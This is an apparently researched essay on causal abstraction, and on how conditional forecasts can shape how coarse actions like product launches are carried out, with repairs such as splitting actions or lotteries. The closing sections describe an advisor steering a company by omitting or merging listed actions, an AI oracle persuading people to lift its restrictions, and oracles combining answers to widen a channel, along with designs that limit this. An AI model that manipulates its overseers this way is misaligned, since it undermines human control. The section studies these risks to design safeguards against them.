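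An α-approximate abstraction provides this guarantee with ε = 2α. If each fine action's chance of success is within α of the coarse prediction, the chances for any two fine actions differ by at most 2α. In the original launch example, careful launches succeed 60 percent of the time and careless ones 10 percent. The best single prediction is 35 percent, which is off by 25 points in both cases, so the leak can be as large as 50 points. If the company introduced a checklist that raised the success rate of careless launches to 56 percent, the leak could be no larger than 4 points.

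By the same reasoning, a leak can be too small to change a decision. If changing the forecast can shift the outcome by at most ε under one action and ε′ under another, it cannot reverse the order of the two actions when their outcomes differ by more than ε + ε′.

As with the mixture formula, the analyst has to apply the argument separately to each kind of case that staff might treat differently. Otherwise the analyst would miss the 80-point leak between television and online launches, which have the same average success rate.

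### Why the right average gives no protection

Beckers and colleagues also offer a less strict measure, which averages the error over an "intervention distribution". In this distribution, the modeller specifies how likely each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention is. In principle, somebody could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and a model of the room's average temperature would then predict badly. A heater with a fan almost never does this, so the modeller can give that case very little weight.

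This is reasonable for a heater, because its fan mixes the air the same way whatever the prediction, but a launch team may respond to the prediction. Suppose the team has been careful in 99 percent of past launches, and a coarse model predicts a 60 percent chance of success. The model is exactly right for careful launches and 50 points too high for careless ones, so its average error over those launches is half a point. If that grim forecast makes the team careless, it is wrong by 50 points.

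In general, if the average error is α, the error for a fine action that people use with frequency w can be as large as α/w, so the average can hide larger errors for rarer actions.

A coarse model can even be exactly right on average and still have a leak. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, deal with summaries that merge actions with different effects. They consider two cheap insurance plans. Insurers approve 90 percent of claims under the good plan and 10 percent under the bad one. Of the cheap plans that one company offers, 80 percent are good, while only 20 percent of the other company's are. A data scientist who records only "cheap" finds an approval rate of

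0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

at the first company and 0.26 at the second.

Earlier theories of abstraction generally don't allow this summary. Xia and Bareinboim allow it by treating "choose a cheap plan" as a random choice between the two plans, with probabilities that depend on the company. They prove that an analyst with the full detailed model can always build such a coarse model that answers every coarse question correctly. In the detailed causal graph, the company affects approval only through the plan, but the coarse graph needs an extra arrow from the company straight to approval, because knowing that a plan is cheap doesn't settle which plan it is.

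If a forecast replaces the company and "launch" replaces "cheap", the extra arrow runs from the forecast to the outcome, which conditional forecasts were supposed to rule out. The gap in the insurance example is 0.48, the difference between the plans' approval rates (0.8) times the difference in how often the companies offer the good plan (0.6). This matches the earlier formula for a leak with two fine actions.

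Taking the mix of fine actions from past records can cause a further error. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) discusses what it should mean to set a total made up of several parts. If we wait until the total happens to reach the desired value and then see what follows, we are observing the total rather than setting it. This can make the total appear to have an effect when none of its parts has one.

### What a passing grade leaves open

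The ε guarantee covers only leaks that pass through execution. If customers react directly to the forecast, the leak can be large even when ε is zero.

The check also covers only the outcome the analyst tested. "Spend $10,000 on advertising" passes the check for total kettle sales, but extra sales in the north range from 10 to 30 depending on how the money is split. A company that asks for a forecast of northern sales needs a separate check. Beckers and colleagues let the modeller choose how to measure the distance between outcomes, and suggest giving no weight to features the modeller doesn't care about. This is safe only if nobody later asks for a forecast of one of those features.

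People may also do something outside the allowed set. Beckers and Halpern describe an object with a velocity, height and mass, and a coarse model that records only its kinetic and potential energy. Changing the mass changes both energies, but any combination of energies is still possible at the new mass, because velocity and height can vary. By their rule, then, changing the mass counts as doing nothing in the coarse model. They get a valid abstraction only by forbidding interventions on mass alone. A company can forbid an action in its model, but it can't be sure that nobody will take it, especially if an AI advisor's comments suggest it.

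Recent work on testing abstractions has focused on such omissions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of ten simulated systems, including a gas, a predator-prey population and a computer processor. Each system comes with a coarse explanation known to be right and others that were deliberately broken. The researchers tested over thirty ways of scoring an explanation. Scores based on how well an explanation fitted the data, or on how its outputs varied with its inputs, did not reliably separate valid explanations from broken ones. Scores based on interventions did, but only if the test also disturbed variables that the explanation left out.

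The paper's own score, the Causal Abstraction Error, also varies the omitted variables. It detected all six subtle failures designed as controlled tests, while versions that left those variables alone missed two. About 30 interventions were enough for most of the systems. A company with a good simulation of its launches could copy the method by varying both the things it knows matter and things it believes are irrelevant, such as the launch date or who writes the press release.

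Rare errors take more interventions to find. In one experiment, a faulty explanation of a small neural network that ranked the items in a list went wrong only when the first item was the smallest. This happened less often with longer lists, so the number of interventions needed to find the error rose in proportion to the list's length. If an explanation fails for 1 percent of interventions, an analyst needs about 300 random ones to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

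Méloux and colleagues average the error over randomly chosen interventions, because an average is easier to estimate than a worst case. For forecasts, this has the weakness described above, since a way of launching that comes up in 1 percent of random trials may be the one the team always chooses after bad news. The company should therefore test the ways of launching it expects people to choose after an extreme forecast, even if they have rarely chosen them before.

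The analyst must also fix the summary before seeing the results. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, an analyst who can choose any summary can make any algorithm match any deep neural network perfectly. In experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random settings. A company has the same freedom if it can decide after each launch whether that launch was "proper". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that the choice of permitted summaries is linked to the choice of permitted detailed operations, so the company has to settle both in advance.

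When the company has recorded the parts of each action, it can also use ordinary statistics. *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) provides a test of whether an analyst can safely combine several sub-treatments into one treatment variable.

### Do everyday actions ever pass?

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, doubt that conditions like these are much use outside the laboratory. They argue that in real life, the effect of changing a coarse variable often depends so much on how people change it that it's hard to find even a weak consistency condition that holds.

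A city can reduce traffic on a road by imposing a strict speed limit, which sends drivers onto other roads, or by improving public transport, which doesn't. A household can use less electricity this hour by not starting the dishwasher. Its consumption later in the day depends on whether somebody washes the dishes by hand or starts the machine later.

They also argue that even the direction of causation can depend on the available actions. Take four variables, where X₁ sets the value of Y₁, and Y₂ sets the value of X₂:

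X₁ → Y₁

X₂ ← Y₂

An analyst sees only the average of the two Xs and the average of the two Ys. The table shows how raising one of the variables by 2 affects each average.

| Variable raised by 2 | Average X | Average Y |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | +1 | +1 |
| Y₁ | No change | +1 |
| X₂ | +1 | No change |
| Y₂ | +1 | +1 |

Someone who can change only X₁ and Y₁ will conclude that average X causes average Y, because changing average X changes average Y but not the other way round. Someone who can change only X₂ and Y₂ will conclude the opposite, and both are right about the actions they can take.

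Approximation doesn't help here. Raising X₁ by 10 and lowering X₂ by 8 raises average X by 1 and average Y by 5. Lowering X₁ by 8 and raising X₂ by 10 also raises average X by 1, but lowers average Y by 4. Larger changes to X₁ and X₂ can make the gap between these effects on Y arbitrarily large, so no finite ε covers every way of raising average X by 1.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose defining causation in terms of a set of elementary actions. On their definition, X causes Y if each elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes that relation. Jørgensen and colleagues object that this rules out some useful models, because it requires every variable to have some action that can intervene on it. A model of a treatment's effect can be useful to a doctor because none of the doctor's actions changes that effect.

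Janzing and Garrido Mejia also mention a simpler option, which is to treat the available actions as the only possible interventions and stop asking how the coarse variables affect one another. They compare this to turning the knobs on a machine without trying to understand what happens inside. They object that it gives up on causal understanding, but a decision maker who only wants a forecast for each action loses little by it. That person can list "lower the speed limit" and "run more buses" instead of "reduce traffic". Each action may still be coarse, since a city can run more buses on many different routes, but the differences between the ways of carrying it out may be much smaller.

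The philosopher James Woodward defends coarse causes with the idea of conditional irrelevance. Details are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if varying them doesn't change the effect once the coarse variable's value is fixed. The molecules of a gas can move in countless ways at the same temperature, but in ordinary conditions these differences don't affect the pressure in a container of fixed size. Someone who wants to change the pressure can therefore think about temperature and ignore the individual molecules.

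In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) formalize a closely related idea by putting two detailed states in the same class if setting either one gives the same probabilities for every outcome. This is the coarsest grouping that keeps all the information about effects. In their simulated example, brain cells respond to a horizontal bar in an image with the same probability wherever the bar appears, so an experimenter who knows the bar is present can't predict the response any better by also knowing its position.

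When conditional irrelevance holds exactly, ε is zero, and a forecast can't affect the outcome through how the action is carried out. But Woodward's idea doesn't guarantee that this condition holds for any particular action, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia's examples show how easily it can fail.

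## Grouping detailed actions by their effects, from data

A company can also build its list of actions from records of individual launches, by putting ways of launching that have the same effect under one label. It then doesn't start with "launch" and check whether the label hides important differences. One method for this grouping is causal feature learning, which Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) developed in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* to find which features of an image make a person, an animal or a brain cell respond. An image has too many pixels to study one at a time, much as a launch involves too many choices to list. They suggest also using the method on other detailed data, such as consumer data in marketing, and a software package called CFL now implements it.

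### Same record, same effect

A partition divides a set of things into groups that don't overlap. Causal feature learning uses two partitions of the fine actions. The observational partition puts fine actions b₁ and b₂ in the same group if the outcome Y is equally likely after each of them in the records:

P(Y | b₁) = P(Y | b₂).

The causal partition, the grouping by effects mentioned above, compares the probabilities when somebody sets the action instead:

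P(Y | do(b₁)) = P(Y | do(b₂)).

If each coarse action on a list is one group of the causal partition, execution can't cause a leak.

Chalupka and colleagues illustrate the difference between the partitions with a brain cell that responds to images. A horizontal bar in an image makes the cell more likely to respond, while a vertical bar has no effect. But a hidden factor, such as a nearby tree, puts vertical bars in the image and also makes the cell respond more often. The table uses probabilities from Chalupka (2017), *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*.

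| Image | Response rate in the records | Response rate when an experimenter sets the image |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0% | 17% |
| Vertical bar only | 33% | 17% |
| Horizontal bar only | 67% | 83% |
| Both bars | 100% | 83% |

The observational partition has four groups and the causal partition has two. A tree is nearby half the time whether or not the experimenter draws a vertical bar on the image, so the response rate without a horizontal bar is the average of 0 and 33 percent.

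### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In this example, each causal group consists of two whole observational groups, so the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, the causal partition is almost always a coarsening. When it is, two fine actions with the same success rate in the records have the same effect, so an experimenter needs to test only one action from each observational group.

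The theorem applies when the actions, outcomes and hidden common causes each have finitely many possible values and the outcome doesn't affect the action. The version in Chalupka's thesis also fixes the causal partition and a grouping of the actions by how often they occur under each state of the hidden causes. Among the probability distributions that fit both, the exceptions have measure zero, so picking the remaining probabilities at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of producing an exception. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, point out that this is reassuring only if such a random pick is a sensible model of how real distributions arise.

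Actions with different effects can fall into the same observational group only by coincidence. Suppose half a company's products are sound and half are flawed. Online launches succeed 80 percent of the time with sound products and 40 percent with flawed ones, while shop launches succeed 60 and 20 percent of the time. If the company chose the channel at random, online launches would succeed 60 percent of the time and shop launches 40 percent. But suppose it has launched three-quarters of its flawed products online and three-quarters of its sound ones in shops. Both channels then have a success rate of exactly 50 percent in the records, which puts them in the same observational group.

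If the company had used 74 percent instead of 75 percent, the recorded rates would be 50.4 and 49.6 percent. Exact ties of this kind are therefore extremely unlikely, as the theorem implies, but near ties are not. By the usual approximation, the company would need about 61,000 launches in each channel to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this 0.8-point difference.

Chalupka also acknowledges that, by the mathematical standard that makes coincidences infinitely rare, it is just as rare for two actions to have exactly the same effect. The method assumes that groups of actions with equal effects do exist in nature, and that a match in the records comes from such a group rather than from a coincidence. This is plausible for a bar that can appear anywhere in an image, but less so for launches, because managers pick a channel to suit the product.

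### From records to groups

The method has four main steps:

1. Use the records to estimate how likely each outcome is after each fine action.
2. Put fine actions with similar estimates into clusters, erring on the side of too many clusters.
3. Take one fine action from each cluster and measure its effect in an experiment.
4. Merge the clusters whose experiments give the same result.

A company that groups 500 ways of launching into six clusters would need to test six ways instead of 500. It can then train a classifier, a program that assigns cases to groups, to sort ways of launching that were not in the original data.

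Chalupka and colleagues tried this on computer-generated images with bars. They trained a neural network on the causal groups, then had it change each image as little as possible to turn the response on or off. At first, almost 40 percent of the changes failed. They measured the true response to the altered images, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. After twenty rounds, only about 6 percent of the changes failed, and the network had learned to add or remove horizontal bars and leave vertical ones alone. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, human annotators judged what the altered images showed, and the errors again fell from round to round.

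The network often misjudged the effects of new, altered images until it had experimental results for similar ones. Anyone who sorts actions this way could have the same problem with new actions.

The best-known use of real data is a study of the Pacific climate, *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues, 2016). The researchers took 13,140 maps of wind near the equator and the same number of sea temperature maps, covering 1979 to 2014. They asked the algorithm for four groups of each and gave it no information about El Niño, the periodic warming of the eastern Pacific. In one temperature group, about 75 percent of the maps were more than half a degree Celsius warmer than normal in the region scientists use to define El Niño. In another, about 85 percent were more than half a degree colder, which indicates the opposite phase, La Niña.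 El Niño maps appeared only with unusually westerly winds along the equator, and made up about a quarter of the maps in those conditions.

Ordinary clustering, which groups maps that look alike, didn't separate El Niño from La Niña as well, even with as many as 16 groups. As a check, the researchers shuffled the weeks so that the winds no longer matched the temperatures. All four wind groups then had nearly the same temperature probabilities, as they should have, because the shuffled winds held no information about temperature.

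The study stopped after the clustering because nobody can set the wind over the Pacific. Wind and sea temperature also affect each other, and the theorem doesn't cover such feedback. The groups are therefore hypotheses about causes, which the researchers suggest testing in climate models. To simplify, they also compared the average temperature map for each wind pattern instead of the full range of possible maps. Two wind patterns with the same average map could carry different risks of extreme heat. A company that forecasts only success or failure avoids this problem, because the average of a yes-or-no outcome is its probability.

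Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, extended the theorem to continuous outcomes, such as income, by sorting them into bins. They applied the method to an experiment that randomly offered people job training, and grouped the participants by age, education and whether they got the training. Young people who had no training often landed in the same group as young people who did, which suggests that training made little difference to them. This fits a standard regression, in which training raised the incomes of people older than average by about $2,900 more than those of younger people. A difference that large would arise by chance about 1 percent of the time if age didn't matter. "Offer training" therefore needs separate forecasts for older and younger people.

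However, the groups weren't stable. When Huang and colleagues asked for four groups without binning the incomes, one group consisted entirely of untrained people. When they binned the incomes, they reported results for 13 different numbers of bins, and this group appeared in only two of them. They attribute this partly to randomness in the algorithm.

Another test used data from a trial that gave 3,347 people a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, a free subscription to the *Washington Times*, or no subscription. The estimated effects on political views were statistically insignificant in the original analysis, and they remained so when group labels replaced details such as age and voting history. This is weak evidence that the groups kept the details that matter, because there was no clear effect to preserve.

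### Six ways to launch a product

Suppose a company has learned from experiments the effects of six ways to launch a product. The numbers are invented, and expected profit is calculated assuming that a successful launch brings in $200,000 and a failed one brings in nothing.

| Way of launching | Chance of success | Cost | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full testing by own staff | 60% | $70,000 | $50,000 |
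| Full testing by contractors | 60% | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Full testing by contractors on overtime | 60% | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| Spot checks by own staff | 30% | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Spot checks by contractors | 30% | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Spot checks by contractors on overtime | 30% | $40,000 | $20,000 |

If the list contains only "launch", a forecast can move the chance of success by 30 points by changing how the team tests the product. Grouping the six ways by their chance of success gives two actions, "launch with full testing" and "launch with spot checks". Suppose the company chooses full testing, and after reading the forecast the team uses the three versions with probabilities w₁, w₂ and w₃. These add up to one, so the chance of success is

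0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂ + 0.6w₃ = 0.6.

The forecast can change the three probabilities but not their total. The only correct forecast of success is 60 percent, provided the team actually carries out full testing.

The advisor's forecast can still influence the cost of full testing, even though the list blocks all influence on success. If the advisor forecasts a cost of $110,000, the manager may set aside that much, and the team may then spend it on contractors' overtime. If the advisor forecasts $70,000, the manager may budget for the company's own staff. Either forecast would turn out to be correct.

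The cost forecast could also change which action is more profitable. Full testing has an expected profit of $10,000 to $50,000, depending on who does it, and spot checks $20,000 to $50,000. To keep the forecast from influencing the cost as well, the company would have to group the six ways by both success and cost. No two ways cost the same, so this would leave six separate actions.

A grouping of actions is only guaranteed to be unambiguous for the outcome it was built to predict. In Chalupka and colleagues' later simulation of a hundred brain cells, a horizontal bar in an image sets off a pulse of activity 80 percent of the time, and a vertical bar sets off a rhythm 80 percent of the time. "Show a vertical bar" is therefore well defined for forecasting the rhythm but ambiguous for forecasting the pulse, which has an 80 percent chance of occurring if the image also has a horizontal bar and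 no chance if it doesn't. From 10,000 images, the algorithm recovered the four groups needed to predict both responses. Chalupka makes the same point about the Pacific winds, which would generally fall into different groups if the outcome were average American income instead of sea temperature.

### Grouping by what the decision maker wants

Kinney and Watson argue that a grouping should depend on what the decision maker cares about. They imagine someone deciding whether to smoke, and which brand. In their invented figures, the chance of dying between about 70 and 90 is 69.8 percent for a Marlboro smoker and 70.2 percent for a smoker of another brand. Causal feature learning puts the brands in separate groups because of such tiny differences. It can also group outcomes that are as likely as each other under every action. Here it would combine dying before 50 with dying after 90, although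 hardly anyone would regard these as the same.

Their alternative starts from utilities, numbers that represent how much the decision maker values each combination of action and outcome. Actions with the highest expected utility form one group, and all others form an inferior group. With their figures, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, compared with 1,772 for Marlboro and 1,729 for other brands, so both smoking options go into the inferior group.

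This grouping ignores trivial differences and takes into account how the decision maker values each action. In one of Kinney and Watson's simulations, two actions led to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, but the decision maker valued them differently, with expected utilities of 4.5 and 7.5. The original method merged these actions, while Kinney and Watson's kept them separate. Kinney and Watson also re-analysed the Pacific data for an imaginary person who strongly prefers a sea temperature of about 26°C. Their method picked out one distinctive wind pattern, an extreme form of the westerly wind associated with El Niño, whereas the original method picked out four.

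This grouping appeals to companies using forecasts because switching between members of the best group can't reduce expected utility. In the launch table, if the company cares only about expected profit, the best group contains full testing and spot checks by the company's own staff, which both have an expected profit of $50,000. A forecast can still affect which of the two the team uses, and so move the chance of success between 30 and 60 percent. An advisor asked for the chance of success may therefore still have several correct answers to choose from.

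The other group is riskier because it contains the remaining four ways of launching, whose expected profits range from $10,000 to $40,000. The company would have to choose from this group if its own staff were busy, and a forecast that led the team to the worst option instead of the best would cost the company $30,000 on average. Kinney and Watson's procedure for sorting records is safer because it groups actions only if they have equal expected utility. That rule would give five groups if applied to the true effects in the launch table, and a forecast that influenced the choice within a group could not change the expected profit.

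Grouping actions by utility also means that the groups change when the utilities do. If a successful launch brought in $300,000, full testing by the company's own staff would be the single best option. Kinney and Watson consider the objection that their method only restates the decision maker's interests instead of discovering anything about the world. They reply that discovery always serves some goal. This is a fair answer for a company making its own list, but that list may not protect another company with different goals.

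### How errors in the groups become leaks

The launch table gives exact success rates, but a real company has only estimates. Suppose two ways of launching have true success rates of 55 and 65 percent, and the company has tried each 100 times. A standard test would miss the difference about 70 percent of the time. If the company then listed the two as one action, a forecast could change the chance of success by up to 10 points, because a leak through execution can be as large as the biggest difference in success rates within a group.

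Statisticians who run experiments with many combinations of treatments face a similar problem. *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs* (2026) uses an approach that merges combinations whose expected outcomes are statistically indistinguishable. With little data, almost all combinations are indistinguishable, so a company that applied this rule mechanically would get its shortest list of actions when its evidence was weakest. To limit leaks, the company should merge two actions only when it has enough data to establish that any difference between their effects is small. If two ways of launching have each succeeded in 60 percent of trials, it needs about 740 trials of each for a 95 percent confidence interval that excludes differences larger than five percentage points.

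Few companies have that much data on every way of acting. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) deals with systems that choose among thousands or millions of actions, such as recommending a particular film or song. At that scale, standard estimates of how well a new selection rule would work can vary too much to be useful. The paper's method estimates an effect for each cluster of actions, then uses a separate model to estimate what remains of each action's effect. A company could use a similar model to estimate how much the effects of its fine actions differ within a group, and therefore how large a leak might be.

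Huang and colleagues show that large sets of actions can be divided into approximate groups, where any sufficiently large part of a group has nearly the same average effect as the whole. Like the average error discussed earlier, this looser standard doesn't limit how much a single fine action's effect can differ from the rest.

Confounding can also produce the wrong groups, as with the online and shop launches. Huang and colleagues consider random assignment necessary for the method to show that a treatment affects some people more than others. Their study of American neighbourhoods had no random assignment, so they first matched neighbourhoods where a measure of historical mortgage discrimination had risen with similar ones where it hadn't. Matching can balance recorded characteristics, such as income and unemployment, but can't be relied on to balance unrecorded ones. Even with data from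 a perfect experiment, the method can wrongly group two ways of launching that succeed equally often overall but suit different products, as the television and online launches did.

If a way of launching never appears in the records, the classifier has to guess its group, as the neural network did with the altered images. The recorded actions may also be too coarse. "Full testing by own staff", for example, could cover both experienced and inexperienced testers. Chalupka and colleagues assume that no recorded action combines more detailed actions that belong in different groups, and leave open what happens if one does.

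To use this method, the company needs to know only which of the six ways of launching have equal success rates, which can be easier to find out than the rates themselves. If it already knew the rates, it would have little need for a forecast. Past launches might show that contractors test as well as the company's own staff, even if nobody knows how well the next product will sell. The company could then list "launch with full testing" and ask the advisor how likely that is to succeed this time. This works only if what was equivalent for past products is also equivalent for the new one. The company could ask the advisor to judge that too, but the advisor would then influence which differences the list leaves out.

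## Choosing how finely to define the actions, and what to do when that is not enough

Once a company knows that some ways of launching a product work better than others, it has to stop the forecast from affecting which one the team uses. It can list each way separately, settle the execution in advance, list a whole plan, keep the forecast from the team, or draw lots.

### Five repairs for the same leak

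The company in the earlier example should launch products for older buyers on television and the rest online. Half its products are for older buyers, and launches succeed 90 percent of the time in the right channel and 10 percent in the wrong one. Suppose the advisor can tell which buyers a product suits and the launch team can't. If the company lists only "launch", without specifying a channel, the advisor's message can lead the team to choose either one.

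| Repair | Success rate | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| List "launch on television" and "launch online" separately | 90% | Honest forecasts for each product |
| Commit in advance to television | 50% | The team keeps to television |
| List the plan "television for older buyers' products, online for the rest" | 90% | Someone other than the advisor can tell the products apart |
| Keep the forecast from the team | 50% | No hint of the forecast reaches the team |
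| Choose the channel by lot | 50% | The team follows the draw |

Splitting the action lets the company use what the advisor knows. The forecast still affects the channel, but now through the company's choice between two listed actions, which is how conditional forecasts are supposed to work. Splitting works well when the differences are few, easy to observe and under the company's control. It works badly for effort, because listing "launch carefully" as an action doesn't make the team careful.

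Dividing the actions more finely doesn't always reduce a forecast's influence, though Hudson writes that it does. Splitting "launch" by day of the week doesn't help if the day doesn't matter. A split can even expose a leak that averaged out under the coarse label. In the earlier case where low forecasts discourage half the teams and high ones make the other half complacent, "launch" has no leak on average, but listing the two kinds of team separately would give two actions that each leak 50 points. Splitting never makes the worst case worse, though, because it can't increase the largest difference between members of a group.

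Committing to one way of acting keeps the list short. It works well when one way is nearly always best, or when the company cares more about a reliable forecast than about adapting to each case. The company has to commit before anyone reads the forecast, since otherwise the forecast can influence the commitment. In the table, committing loses 40 points compared with matching the channel to the product. A commitment also fails if nobody can enforce it. For example, a contract can specify who tests the product and for how long, but not how hard they concentrate.

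Unlike a commitment, a plan can specify different actions for different circumstances, so it suits actions that unfold over time. However, the number of possible plans grows quickly. Suppose a company decides at launch, and again after each of three monthly sales reports, whether to advertise that month. If each report is either good or bad, the company could face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 situations, which makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible plans. The plan also must not refer to the forecast. "Take extra care if the forecast is below 50 percent" has no fixed success rate, and neither does a plan that relies on the advisor to say which buyers a product suits. People may also abandon the plan when a new forecast arrives.

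Keeping the forecast from the team suits organisations where one person decides and others carry out the decision, but it can't help a surgeon who does both. The team may guess from the decision to launch that the forecast was good. That alone doesn't cause a leak, because the team has the same clue after every forecast that leads to a launch. The leak returns if the manager's budget or deadline varies with the forecast. The team also loses useful information. In the earlier example of a note naming a fault to check, hiding the note would lower the chance of success by 25 percentage points.

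A lottery fixes how often the team uses each way of acting, whatever the forecast. It suits choices that someone can assign, such as the nurse or the channel, when nobody yet knows which option is better. Unlike the test described earlier, which randomizes the forecast people read, this lottery randomizes what they do. The drawback is that the team sometimes uses the worse option. If the company tossed a coin between careful and careless testing, it would succeed 35 percent of the time instead of 60. But it would soon learn which was better, since by the earlier approximation a difference that large takes only about 11 launches of each kind to detect. It could then list the two separately or commit to the better one.

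### A million ways to launch a product

Splitting soon produces too many actions. If a launch involves 20 yes-or-no details, such as whether to advertise on television or launch before Christmas, there are

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

fine actions. A company with records of 1,000 launches has tried fewer than one in a thousand of them. At ten launches a day, it would need about 287 years to try each one once.

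The advisor therefore has to forecast the results of most of these actions without any precedent. If it assumes that each detail changes the chance of success by a fixed amount, whatever the other details are, it has to estimate only 21 numbers, one for each of the 20 details plus a starting point. But this assumption fails for the choice between television and online launches, because the better channel depends on the product. Letting each pair of details interact adds another 190 numbers, and the assumption may still be wrong. A very fine list can therefore stop the leak but leave the advisor making forecasts that nobody can check.

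The company can compromise by listing only the details that matter most. Suppose three of the 20 details each change the chance of success by 10 points, the other 17 each change it by half a point, and the effects add up. Listing the three large ones gives eight actions, with an average of 125 past launches each. The forecast can still influence the 17 small details, but this leak can change each action's chance of success by at most 17 × 0.5 = 8.5 points. The best of the eight actions leads the next best by 10 points when the small details are the same, so the leak can't change which action is best.

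Listing a fourth detail would double the list and lower the limit by only half a point. It would take less work to combine two repairs by listing the three large details and settling the 17 small ones with a standing checklist. That closes the leak if the team follows the checklist, and loses at most 8.5 points even if every choice on the checklist is wrong.

### Searching a long list

Hudson's halving search, described earlier, can handle a long list of actions because the number of comparisons grows only with log |A|, where |A| is the number of actions. Doubling the list adds one comparison, so 1,048,576 actions take 20 comparisons.

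Suppose a company can launch now or next year, and carefully or carelessly. A careful launch has a 60 percent chance of success now and a 45 percent chance next year, while a careless one has a 10 percent chance now and a 5 percent chance next year. The company first compares "now" with "next year". The forecast for "now" has to describe what will happen if the company keeps the two "now" options and continues the search. It would then choose careful over careless, so the honest forecast is 60 percent. By the same reasoning, the honest forecast for "next year" is 45 percent. The company therefore keeps "now" and then chooses to launch carefully.

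However, "launch now" is a coarse action in the first comparison, and later forecasts determine how the company will carry it out. Suppose the advisors would later report a 5 percent chance of success for a careful launch and 10 percent for a careless one. The company would then launch carelessly, so a first forecast of 10 percent for "now" would be correct. Because the forecast for next year is 45 percent, the company would wait and give up 15 percentage points.

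The search can still work because the 5 percent forecast for a careful launch is a lie. Suppose the advisors are honest in every round and each action at the end of the search has a fixed chance of success, whatever the advisors forecast. Then the forecasts in the last round leave only one correct forecast in the round before, and so on back to the start, even if the groups in between are coarse. But if "launch now, carefully" still has two correct forecasts because the team reacts to what it hears, every group that contains it can also have more than one.

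Hudson gets this honesty by having at least two advisors compete on accuracy. The proof assumes they all know the true probabilities, and it covers only equilibria, in which no advisor can gain by changing its own forecasts. It also sets a constant in the payment formula to zero, so the advisors earn no fixed bonus for each comparison. Such a bonus would give them a reason to steer the search towards the half with more comparisons left.

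Real advisors know different things and make mistakes. If each comparison had an independent 2 percent chance of discarding the half that contains the best action, a search of 20 comparisons would discard that action about a third of the time, though it might still find one nearly as good. The advisors also have to know what the company will want later. If the manager starts worrying about costs after the first comparison and switches to a cheaper kind of launch, the forecast for "now" will have been wrong.

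Hudson also proves that a single comparison can be enough. An advisor paid for accuracy first predicts which action the company will finally take, and the company compares that action with all the others as one group. If the predicted action is the best, the company takes it and the prediction comes true. Otherwise the company searches the other group and takes something else, so the prediction is false. This saves the company 19 comparisons, but the advisor has to work out the best of a million actions in advance. The advisor also has to forecast the result of a search through the other 1,048,575 actions.

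### Who writes the list

An advisor that writes the list of actions can steer the company without making a false forecast. Suppose the company can guarantee a careful launch. If the list contains "launch carefully", "launch carelessly" and "hold off", honest forecasts lead the company to launch carefully. If the advisor omits "launch carefully", the company holds off, which halves its chance of success but, as before, improves the advisor's average Brier score. Testing the listed actions would not reveal the problem.

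Merging actions can have the same effect. If the advisor combines "launch carefully" and "launch carelessly" into "launch", and the discouraged team launches, 10 percent is again a correct forecast.

The company should therefore settle the list of actions before it sees any forecasts, with help from the people who will do the work. It can let the advisor suggest new actions but not remove or merge any. If the forecasts are honest and accurate, adding actions can't make the company's best option worse, but removing or merging them can. The company still has to check that each suggestion is specific enough, since an action with no precedent may have a leak of its own.

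In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) have people list the allowed answers for a different reason. They worry that a very capable AI system might write a message persuading someone to lift its restrictions, so their "low-bandwidth" oracle can choose only from answers that people believe are safe, such as yes and no.

Several answers can be dangerous together even if each is safe alone. Two oracles that each choose one of 32 answers can jointly choose one of 1,024 messages, so Armstrong and O'Rourke use several oracles only if they can check and reward each answer before asking the next oracle. Hudson's search can't meet this condition because nobody sees an outcome until the last comparison is over. By then, 20 choices between two halves have narrowed over a million actions to one. A company that uses the search should first remove any action it would never be willing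 to take.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a counterfactual oracle, which doesn't need a list of actions. After the oracle answers, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time, people read the answer, but only after the oracle has received a reward of zero and shut down. The reward is

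R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads the answer, so it does best by reporting the average value of F in that case. A hidden answer can't affect F, which means there is exactly one correct answer and nothing to gain from manipulating readers.

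A small neural network was trained to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction p for a company that would otherwise have earned b, the company's profit became 0.7b + 0.6p. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when they were published. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The only prediction that would come true after publication is 10.5.

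This makes the design better for warnings than for decisions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the predictions to stop them from coming true. It also proposes a version that hides answers only in the model the AI system uses for planning. People would still get real answers, but the forecast would depend on how well the model describes a world in which nobody reads the forecast.

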